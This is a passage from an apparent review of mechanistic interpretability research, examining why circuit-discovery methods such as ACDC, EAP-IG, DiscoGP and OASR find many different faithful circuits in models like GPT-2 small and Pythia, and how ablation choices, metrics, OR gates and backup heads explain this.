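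The GPT-2 small circuits did better on IOI, with errors between 0.10 and 0.14. Three of the seven settings returned the same 20 edges, and two more overlapped with that set by about 0.7 and 0.8. But EAP-IG on activations returned only five edges, one of which was among the 20, and its error was 0.10. On the agreement task, seven of eight settings returned the same single edge, while the eighth returned 21 different edges with about the same error. Very different circuits had similar scores on both tasks, but the agreement test is not demanding, since a single edge can pass it.

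Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings and the prompt sample together on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. The resulting 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of these edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30%. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. As with the DiscoGP seeds, the circuits differ, but their edges come from a limited set.

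In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the embedded tokens, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. Reporting only that the prompts were "noised" therefore leaves out a setting that affects the circuit.

### A grid of seven choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used EAP and close relatives to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices together: the discovery objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt variant and sample of prompts. The larger aim was to find out whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the plan before the main experiment, and took every option from a published implementation.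 One of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations.

For each combination, a rule tied to the metric selected a circuit size between 10 and 10,000 edges. No circuit satisfied the rule for 8,279 combinations. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit, and Mahale compared all 28.6 million pairs of these circuits. The mean overlap was 0.14 and the median was 0.04. Only 1% of pairs had an overlap above 0.8.

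These figures do not measure overlap among equally faithful circuits, because the circuits passed unequal and sometimes weak tests. Of the 3,960 combinations tested with each metric, 3,947 passed on comprehensiveness, which usually means how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. Only 877 passed on sufficiency, which usually means how much performance the circuit retains by itself. More than half of the final circuits therefore passed a test that almost nothing failed and that does not require a circuit to perform the task alone. Average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size, and 0.51 is barely better than guessing between two names. The circuits also agreed on individual prompts almost no more often than their accuracies would produce by chance.

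Differences in size also lower the overlap. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a circuit of 10 edges can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%. Given the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, the overlap could not exceed 4% in 47% of all pairs, whichever edges the methods chose. The observed median of 4% is therefore close to what the sizes alone would produce. If every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one, and circuits of equal size were identical, the mean overlap would be only 29%. The observed mean of 14% is about half of that, so the circuits do differ in their edges, but much less than the raw figure suggests.

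Mahale also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. The interaction between ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8%, which means that the effect of an ablation depended heavily on the prompts that supplied its values. Ablation alone accounted for 4.4%, the threshold for 4.1% and the metric for 0.7%, while 11.5% was unexplained. Ablation and corruption therefore largely determine how many edges the rule selects, but this analysis doesn't measure how much they affect which edges a circuit of a given size contains.

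### ACDC against EAP-IG

Makou and colleagues compared two discovery methods, ACDC and EAP-IG, in five Pythia models on a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target word next. For each ACDC circuit, they built an EAP-IG circuit from the same number of top-ranked edges. The chance overlaps below are calculated from the average proportion of edges that ACDC kept.

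| Model | Overlap | Chance overlap | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at same size | Larger EAP-IG circuit: size relative to ACDC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.5×, 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 2×, 0.49 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 3×, 0.58 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3×, 0.58 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 5×, 0.60 |

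The two methods' circuits overlap well above chance in every model, so the methods find some of the same structure. The overlap falls as the models grow, but the overlap expected by chance falls faster, because ACDC keeps a smaller proportion of the edges in larger models. The decline is therefore not good evidence that the methods disagree more in larger models.

But the circuits are far from equally faithful. EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's get at most 24% of prompts right, and only 2% in Pythia-1.4B. Makou and colleagues say that EAP-IG needs 1.5 to 5 times as many edges for comparable faithfulness, but they required only half of the full model's accuracy. In the four larger models, the enlarged circuits still score 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.88 to 0.96 for ACDC. The reported overlaps are for the smaller EAP-IG circuits, most of which do not work, so they don't show how much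 equally faithful circuits from the two methods overlap.

Part of the problem is how the edges were selected. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not form a connected route from input to output. Makou and colleagues took the top k edges instead of using the greedy selection rule that Hanna and colleagues prefer. The low accuracies are therefore evidence about EAP-IG with top-k selection, and a better selection rule might narrow the gap.

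Seth and colleagues tested CD-T (contextual decomposition), which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. Its IOI circuit recovered 89% of the model's performance when everything outside the circuit was given corrupted values, and 100% when it was set to zero instead. But CD-T's 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads that Seth and colleagues used as the standard IOI circuit, and twelve of them were MLP blocks. The three EAP variants each found nine or ten of the standard heads.

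This does not mean that CD-T found a separate circuit. Wang and colleagues had traced the behaviour to attention heads, so a method that ranks MLP blocks highly will score badly against their list. The faithfulness scores were also measured on a larger circuit than the top 15 components. Seth and colleagues fixed the sparsity at 0.3, which kept 371 of 528 components in a Llama model. If it kept a similar share in GPT-2 small, the CD-T circuit could easily contain standard heads ranked below fifteenth.

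### Edge-level and source-level tests

Very different circuits can also get the same score on a component-level test, which Makou and colleagues call source-level, because this test keeps edges that neither search selected. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges.

A source-level test can keep far more edges than the circuit contains. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. If a circuit contains any of them, the test keeps all 409. Suppose that, of these edges, one circuit contains only the edge to the output and another contains only an edge to an MLP block. The test keeps the same 409 edges for both circuits, although they share none from this head. If the same is true of every other component, the two circuits have no edges in common but must receive identical scores.

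Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the copying task. They ran ACDC on five sets of prompts that differed in how common the words were, and kept the edges it selected for all five. Depending on the model, these shared edges had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 in an edge-level test and 0.51 to 0.99 in a source-level test. The gain from the source-level test rose from 0.22 in Pythia-70M to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B.

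A gain of 0.85 is only possible because the shared set is incomplete. The full ACDC circuits already have edge-level accuracies of about 0.9 in the four larger models, so a source-level test can add little to them. Source-level testing therefore hides the difference between an incomplete circuit and a working one. Keeping more edges does not raise every metric, however. In the IOI retest by Miller and colleagues, the logit difference was higher when they ablated single edges than when they ablated whole components.

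Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is defined, so a circuit defined as a set of edges needs an edge-level test. This matters most when researchers compare several circuits. If they measure overlap between edges but test faithfulness at the source level, circuits with low overlap can get equal scores because the test restored the edges on which they differed.

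## How many faithful circuits does one model contain?

Changing a seed or a setting finds alternative circuits only by chance, and agreement between runs does not rule out alternatives. Some researchers have therefore searched for alternatives deliberately. In language models, they penalize the search for reusing edges from circuits it has already found, which can give a lower bound on the number of faithful circuits. Only testing every possible circuit can give the total, and researchers have done this in very small networks.

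### A search that avoids its earlier results

Chen and colleagues built Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion (OASR) on top of DiscoGP, the mask-training method that sets removed edges to zero. It works as follows:

1. Run DiscoGP as usual and store the edges of the resulting sheaf as a set R.
2. Add a term to the training loss that grows with the number of edges from R that the search expects to keep.
3. Train new masks with this loss to obtain another sheaf.
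4. Repeat, penalizing edges that earlier runs selected.

The full loss is

L = L_fidelity + λs · L_sparsity + λc · L_complete + λo · L_overlap(R),

where the three λs are weights that the researcher sets. The fidelity and completeness terms are the same as in DiscoGP. The other two terms are

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) · sum over all edges e of σ(l_e)

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · sum over the edges e in R of σ(l_e).

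Here |E| is the number of edges in the graph and l_e is the learned parameter for edge e. The sigmoid function σ turns this parameter into the probability that the noisy mask keeps the edge at a given training step. L_sparsity is therefore the expected share of the model's edges that are in the sheaf, and L_overlap is the expected number of reused edges divided by |E|.

Keeping a new edge adds λs/|E| to the loss, while reusing an edge from R adds more, (λs + λo)/|E|. If two edges can replace each other and the first run kept one of them, the second run will tend to keep the other. If nothing can replace an edge, dropping it hurts fidelity more than it reduces the penalty, so the search keeps it again.

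An edge can also survive repulsion merely because the alternative is longer. If a chain of three new edges could replace one edge of R, the chain would add a penalty of 3λs/|E|, and reusing the old edge would add a smaller one unless λo is more than twice λs. The edges that two sheaves still share after repulsion may therefore not be necessary for the task.

### Two sheaves for IOI

On IOI in GPT-2 small, OASR found one sheaf of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Each scored 100% with every other edge set to zero, and removing either one left the model with about 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. The sheaves share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges (4.1%), compared with an overlap of 18.5% for two DiscoGP runs without the penalty.

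This overlap is about twice the chance level, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, with a standard deviation of six or seven edges. Chance doesn't explain the other 50 shared edges, but some overlap is unavoidable because both sheaves have to connect the input to the output. The shared edges are mostly in the early layers. In the middle and later layers, the sheaves share almost no edges and distribute their edges differently across layers.

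Chen and colleagues present this pair as the one with the lowest overlap they found. Both sheaves are also larger than any in the series of 20 penalized runs they report for the same task. In that series, the first two sheaves share 213 of 1,654 edges, an overlap of 12.9%. The most extreme pair can prove that such pairs exist, but 12.9% is a better guide to how much two penalized runs will typically overlap.

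The complement accuracies make it less clear that the two sheaves are independent mechanisms. Removing the first sheaf removes only 96 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges. The second sheaf can do the task perfectly by itself, yet the model's accuracy falls to chance without the first. The sheaves are therefore not parallel in the sense of Wang and colleagues' hypothetical model, where removing one of two parallel circuits left the other working.

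One plausible reason is that some of the 96 shared edges may be essential to both sheaves. The other is that the second sheaf may work only when the roughly 30,000 edges outside it are turned off, and fail when they add their usual signals. Running the second sheaf without the 96 shared edges would help distinguish these explanations, because interference from outside edges could not cause a failure in that test.

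The completeness term in the loss encourages this kind of result. A sheaf scores well on that term only if the rest of the model fails at the task, so the search favours sheaves that contain any bottleneck the model has. Two sheaves that both contain the bottleneck must overlap there. A search without the term might therefore find two circuits that can each do the task alone and overlap by less than 4.1%. None of the pairs that Chen and colleagues report is disjoint.

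The scores also measure only one kind of faithfulness. Both IOI sheaves rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but Chen and colleagues do not report how closely either matches the model's probabilities. A stricter metric would probably leave fewer equally faithful circuits, just as the KL loss made their Edge Pruning circuits more alike.

### Other tasks, and nodes against edges

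Chen and colleagues repeated the search on eight other tasks. Across all nine, the edge overlap between paired sheaves ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%. The table shows five of the tasks and also gives the overlap of the components that the edges connect. The number of edges in the paired sheaves is known only for IOI, so the chance figures for edge overlap on the other tasks are based on the average sheaf size for a penalized run.

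| Task | Accuracy of the two sheaves | Edge overlap | Edge overlap by chance | Node overlap | Node overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 54% |
| "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | about 1.2% | 62.1% | 52% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | about 1.0% | 61.4% | 54% |
| "these eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | about 0.7% | 55.3% | 39% |
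| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | about 1.6% | 93.0% | 79% |

Outside IOI, the edge overlaps are several times what chance would produce, so "close to chance" describes these pairs even less well. The overlaps are still far below the 20% to 26% that unpenalized pairs reached on the same tasks. The penalty lowers accuracy somewhat. Every sheaf in the unpenalized pairs scored at least 97%, whereas one of the two sheaves for "herself" or "themselves" scores only 91.3%. The two sheaves in that pair count as equally faithful only if we allow a difference of about seven percentage points.

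The high node overlap gives only modest support to Chen and colleagues' claim that the mechanisms differ mainly in how information flows between components, rather than in which components they use. Each IOI sheaf touches about 70% of the model's nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 54%. On the docstring task, each sheaf touches almost 90%. In most rows, the node overlap exceeds chance by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

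DiscoGP penalizes edges but not nodes, so it does not favor sheaves with few components. A source-level test of these sheaves would therefore have restored most of the model each time.

The distribution of the sheaves' edges across layers varies by task. For one pair of sheaves on grammatical agreement, incoming attention edges in the first peak around layers 6 and 7, while those in the second are spread more evenly, with more in later layers. The two docstring sheaves have nearly the same profile across layers, even though they share only 11% of their combined edges. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to process structured text at particular depths. Similar profiles would also be expected if the sheaves used different edges for similar steps, but counting edges per layer cannot establish that.

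### Twenty penalized searches

Chen and colleagues then ran OASR 20 times on each task, to compare with the 20 runs that differed only in their seeds. On IOI, the number of edges common to all 20 sheaves fell from 20 to 11, and the number found in at least one rose from 6,560 to 7,382, so the ratio of the first to the second halved from 0.30% to 0.15%. Average accuracy stayed at 99.6%, and the worst sheaf scored 98.8%, so the penalty barely reduced accuracy on this task.

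Results on the other tasks were similar, with some exceptions. The common set shrank on eight of the nine tasks and stayed at 17 edges on the ninth. Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every task, but individual sheaves varied more. On one agreement task, the worst sheaf scored 82%, compared with an average of 94%.

The sheaves still shared many edges despite the penalty. The last IOI run returned 824 edges, of which 683 had already appeared in an earlier sheaf. Counting repeats, the 20 sheaves contain 18,570 edges, so the average pair must overlap by at least about 4%, three times the chance level. Twenty random circuits of this size would cover some 14,000 edges, nearly twice as many as the penalized sheaves did. Even with the penalty, the search drew mainly on about a quarter of the model's edges. The remaining edges may be useless for IOI, or the penalty may have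 been too weak to push the search towards them. Only a series of runs with increasing λo could distinguish these explanations, by showing where accuracy starts to fall.

Pythia-160M gave weaker results. Its 20 penalized IOI sheaves shared 39 edges out of 11,470, but they averaged only 80% accuracy on a task where guessing scores 50%. Averages on the other tasks ranged from 80% to 93%. The sheaves for the "herself" or "himself" task had the fewest edges in common, four, and averaged 93% accuracy. But removing one of them still left the model with 69% accuracy on average, so each missed a good part of what the model uses for the task. Low overlap therefore also occurs outside GPT-2 small, but these runs do not show that Pythia-160M contains many circuits as faithful as the IOI sheaves in GPT-2 small.

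### Testing every circuit in a small network

Repeated runs of OASR don't reveal how many sheaves were missed. Testing every possible circuit does, but this is feasible only in tiny networks. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections and therefore 262,144 possible circuits, which a computer can test quickly. With four neurons in each hidden layer, there are 28 connections and 268 million possible circuits. With five, there are more than one trillion.

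The main study of this kind is *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper by Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, which map zeros and ones to a zero or a one, and enumerated the valid explanations of each network. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could also be interpreted as more than one sequence of logic gates. When the team instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one fitted. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size.

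This evidence avoids the main doubt about the language-model experiments. It doesn't depend on a search algorithm, so neither noise nor a poor optimizer can explain the multiple circuits. But the setup is far from real models. Chen and colleagues point out that the networks and tasks are simple and that a circuit in a small MLP is a different object from a set of residual-stream edges in a transformer. Boolean tasks also have very few possible inputs, so a circuit with two binary inputs needs to be right in only four cases to count as error-free.

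*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examined when equivalent circuits become more common, again in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of these circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. Counting circuits can therefore overstate the number of causal pathways in a network.

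### Which circuits to count

A raw count of faithful circuits includes many that differ only in unnecessary parts. Suppose training adds a neuron to the second hidden layer of the 18-connection network, with three incoming connections and one outgoing connection whose weight is zero. All 16 ways of keeping or dropping these four connections leave the output unchanged, so the number of faithful circuits is multiplied by 16, although the network has no new way of computing its output. Wider networks will tend to have more faithful circuits for this reason alone. Likewise, a sheaf with 100 unnecessary edges that can be dropped in any combination represents 2^100 faithful circuits.

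Counting only minimal circuits avoids this, but "minimal" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* distinguishes four, using a toy network that combines five components with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. In a version of that example, v1 copies the input x2, v2 and v3 both copy the input x1, and v4 and v5 both output 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1. Equal values cancel under XOR, so the whole network outputs x2. If removed components contribute zero, exactly four of the 32 circuits also output x2: v1 alone, v1 with v2 and v3, v1 with v4 and v5, and all five components.

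| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is essential | all four |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks the circuit | all four |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of components breaks the circuit | v1 alone |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 alone |

The network therefore has four faithful circuits or one, depending on the definition. A method that tests removals one at a time would not find this network's smallest circuit. Starting from all five components, it would stop immediately because each removal changes the output. It could discover that v2 and v3 are jointly unnecessary only by removing both at once.

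No one has shown that the 20 IOI sheaves are minimal even in the local sense, which would require testing the removal of each of their 900 or so edges separately. They are 20 different faithful circuits, but removing the unnecessary edges could leave fewer than 20 distinct ones. It could also leave 20 circuits with even less in common, if many of the shared edges are unnecessary.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

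Researchers can test every subset of components in a language model if they first narrow the candidates to a small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this with groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 4,096 subsets. It built on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". That result shows that the 18 neurons matter as a group, but not whether removing a different or smaller group would have had the same effect.

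The experiment used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A model has to get from the tower to France, the "bridge", and then from France to Paris. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on the ones each could answer. For each chain, Yavuz copied in neuron activations from a question that asks only for the bridge, and selected the 12 neurons for which this most reduced the model's preference for the final answer. Yavuz then copied in the activations of every possible subset of those 12 and recorded whether the model came to prefer the bridge to the final answer, which in this example means "France" to "Paris".

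| Model | Chains tested | Full group flips the answer | Disjoint subsets each flip it | Typical size of smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 neurons |

The full group flipped the answer in 28 chains, while twelve random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone. Such pairs were much less common when the model was confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains where the final answer led the bridge by less than four logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of four after looking at the Qwen results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

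Simple addition may explain much of this pattern. Yavuz found that the effect of a subset was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' separate effects. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.6 logits. If the lead is 3, any six neurons will flip the answer, which gives 924 minimal subsets and many disjoint pairs. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, so any two minimal subsets must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases and only the threshold differs, so disjoint subsets need not mean that the model has two mechanisms.

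Yavuz stresses that these are groups of neurons, not full circuits. The experiment changes a few activations at the last position of the prompt, leaves the rest of the model intact, and does not trace the connections between the neurons. A subset passes if changing its activations changes the answer, whereas a faithful circuit has to preserve the answer when everything else is ablated. Part of the effect is also disruption, since activations copied from a different chain lowered the lead nearly enough to flip a typical answer. Yavuz also identified the disjoint subsets from the logits, without checking what the model would write. However, the search covered only 12 preselected neurons, so chains where it found no disjoint subsets may have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

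A second experiment shows that zero ablation can make neurons look like several alternative sources of an answer even when they don't carry the answer. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two possible answers, and chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. In eight of the ten questions, separate subsets could each produce at least half of that reduction. But replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any of the questions, and zeroing many different subsets can disturb it.

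### Circuits built from learned features

Many recent circuits use features as their nodes instead of whole components or neurons. A separate network learns these features from the model's activations, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one understandable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses a few active features to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers then trace how the features influence one another and the model's output.

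No one appears to have published an enumeration or repulsion test on feature-level circuits, and Makou and colleagues list whether these circuits are also non-unique as an important open question. The available evidence concerns how circuits vary between prompts. That variation doesn't establish non-uniqueness, because a model may process two prompts differently even if each has only one faithful circuit.

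Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced transcoder features that lead a model to represent a concept such as toxicity. The graphs for different prompts differed in their outer parts but shared a core of features, which the model used early and kept using in later layers. Palit and colleagues consider this consistent with several circuits converging on one representation, but it is equally consistent with one circuit whose outer parts handle the differences between prompts.

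*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that how much circuits agree across prompts depends heavily on the size of the units. The paper extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured what share of its units appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that feature-level circuits are not consistent across prompts either. Finer units allow far more alternative circuits, so a repulsion search over features might find circuits that overlap even less than the edge-level sheaves.

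When circuits are built from features, the units also depend on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features (2025)* reports that SAEs differing only in their random initialization can learn different sets of features, and that the disagreement seems to grow with scale. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders (2026)* ran a similar test on pairs of transcoders, counting a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a close match for it. A dictionary of one million features contained only about 22,000 stable ones. In most configurations tested, more than half of the features shared by two transcoders corresponded to individual neurons of the original model.

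Differences between two feature circuits can therefore come from their dictionaries rather than from the circuit search. When the dictionaries differ, the circuits' Jaccard overlap is undefined until someone decides which features in the two dictionaries count as the same. A repulsion test could avoid this problem by keeping the dictionary fixed, but it would then find only the alternative circuits that dictionary can express.

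## Why can one model contain many faithful circuits?

Seeds, settings and repulsion affect which circuit a search returns, but a search can return several faithful circuits only if the model contains them. A model can contain several because some of its paths do the same job at the same time, some take over only when others fail, and some cancel each other out. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical argument that large models should contain many alternative circuits.

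### Two paths to the same answer

Wang and colleagues imagined a model with two parallel circuits. For example, suppose the model answers correctly whenever a score is at least 2, and two paths, P and Q, each add 3 to that score. The intact model scores 6. Removing either path leaves a score of 3, so the answer is still correct. Each path alone is therefore a faithful circuit when measured by accuracy, and the two share no edges. A researcher who removed one path at a time from the full model would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

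When either of two paths is enough to produce the right answer, a greedy search such as ACDC keeps whichever it tests last. It deletes the first path because the answer stays right without it, then keeps the second because deleting both would drop the score to 0.

If the model instead needs a score of 5, neither path is enough on its own, so every search order keeps both and there is only one faithful circuit.

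| Paths kept | Score | Right if 2 is enough? | Right if 5 is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 6 | yes | yes |
| P only | 3 | yes | no |
| Q only | 3 | yes | no |
| neither | 0 | no | no |

As with Yavuz's neurons, only the threshold differs between the two cases. The choice of metric has the same effect, because a researcher who requires a circuit to reproduce the full score of 6 would reject both single paths even where 2 is enough. This is one reason Edge Pruning circuits differed more when they were trained only to produce the right answer.

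A few such choices produce many circuits. If a task takes ten steps and each step can use either of two edges, 20 edges give 1,024 minimal circuits. Two of these chosen at random share five edges on average, about one third of all the edges the two contain. The two DiscoGP circuits for IOI overlap by only 18.5%, which would require about 3.2 equally good edges per step. But 20 runs would then use only about 3,000 different edges, and the actual runs used 6,560. Swapping single edges therefore doesn't fully explain the differences. Some edges may be unnecessary, and some alternatives may be chains of several edges.

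### AND, OR and additive gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies edges by how they combine at the receiving node. (A different team wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) An AND gate requires all its inputs, an OR gate requires any one of them, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately.

The researchers built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER version, where the second outputs 1.5. The receiving node applies a function to the sum of the two outputs, x. The function uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

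| Heads kept | AND: ReLU(x − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | ADDER: ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| first only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all found both heads in the AND and ADDER versions. In the OR version, ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one head. Which head they found depended on the search order for ACDC and on the initial masks for Edge Pruning. EAP found neither head. With both heads active, x is 2, where the OR function is flat, so the slope that EAP uses is zero for each head.

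All three methods normally use noising, which starts from a clean run and corrupts edges. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores clean values. At an OR gate, restoring either input switches the node on, so denoising finds both. At an AND gate, restoring one input does nothing, so denoising can miss AND edges, just as noising can miss OR edges. From this, Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. In this scheme, equally small circuits can differ only in which OR edges they include.

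They then looked for gates in GPT-2 small on IOI by running each search with both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Removing one OR edge had little effect on the output, but this follows almost directly from the labelling. The results for AND and ADDER edges are more informative. Removing two AND edges from the same node did about as much damage as removing one, whereas removing two ADDER edges did much more.

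The OR edges entering a node came almost entirely from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function. For example, several induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before, fed the same later head. AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. This suggests that swapping one OR edge for another often changes which head performs a step without changing the step itself.

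If OR gates cause much of the variation between runs, a search that finds all their edges should vary less. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by extracting 30 circuits with different seeds and counting the edges found in only one circuit of a pair. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, combining noising and denoising reduced the average count by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. The ranking fits the theory, since EAP has no step at which it picks one OR edge over another.

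But the reduction for Edge Pruning is modest. At the overlaps of 0.5 to 0.7 that Bhaskar and colleagues found, two circuits of 1,000 edges would differ in about 350 to 670 edges, so the reduction of 90 edges is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the difference. Some of that reduction may also be unrelated to gates, because the combined version of Edge Pruning averages the masks from two separate optimizations, and averaging reduces random variation whatever its cause.

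The three gate types are also idealized. Real inputs can fall between them, and an edge's label depends on how many edges each search keeps. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates did, but paths with additive contributions can still be interchangeable when the researcher checks only whether the answer is right. By that measure P and Q form an OR gate, although they form an ADDER gate when the researcher measures the score.

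### Simultaneous causes and backup causes

Philosophers of causation have long studied the same problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies their distinctions to neural networks, starting from a standard example of overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle. Checking whether the bottle would have shattered without one of the rocks therefore identifies neither rock as a cause. Ablating one component at a time can miss causes in a neural network for the same reason.

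In preemption, one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Mueller argues that simple ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup. This holds only if the backup compensates incompletely, because removing the first cause would not change the output if the backup compensated fully.

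Mueller (2024) knew of cases of preemption in large language models but of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. Several components often have the same effect, but each usually adds a measurable amount, so ablating them one at a time can still detect them. Mueller also describes how narrow prompts can make different components look interchangeable. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a model name a country. On prompts that always contain both kinds of term, either neuron alone may be enough. More varied prompts would show that the neurons respond to different terms.

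The IOI circuit contains both simultaneous and backup causes. Wang and colleagues found three Name Mover Heads, which are active together. Each attends to the right name and copies it to the output, raising that name's lead. They also found Backup Name Mover Heads, which contribute little in the intact model but start copying the name when a researcher knocks out the regular ones.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, they ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's top answer. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after they ablated layer 18. Some later MLP blocks, which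 normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The numbers from the two-path example show how a backup differs from a path that is already active. The last row assumes the backup restores 70% of what is lost.

| Arrangement | Intact model: P + Q | After removing P | Right if 2 is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
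| Both active | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 3 = 3 | yes |
| Q is a perfect backup | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | yes |
| Q is a partial backup | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2.1 = 2.1 | yes |

Q passes as a faithful circuit in all three rows, but it helps explain how the intact model gets its answer only in the first. If Q is a backup, a circuit made of Q shows what the model can do when damaged. Accuracy after ablation cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to measure what Q contributes in the intact model and check whether that contribution grows when P is removed.

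Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their sheaves are not backups because the alternative circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". Their main test does not establish this. It sets every edge outside a sheaf to zero, which is far more drastic than the interventions that activate backup heads. A sheaf could therefore score 100% by relying on components that contribute little in the intact model.

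Their smallest sheaf has only three edges but gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. The input feeds the first MLP block, the block feeds the value input of head 10.7, and the head feeds the output. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. In the intact model, it lowers the score of the right answer. In the sheaf, the head's query and key receive no input, so it should attend equally to every position. If "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, the head would then lower John's score more, which would put Mary, the right answer, ahead. If this explanation is right, the sheaf solves the task with a component that hinders the intact model.

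### Why removing a component may do little

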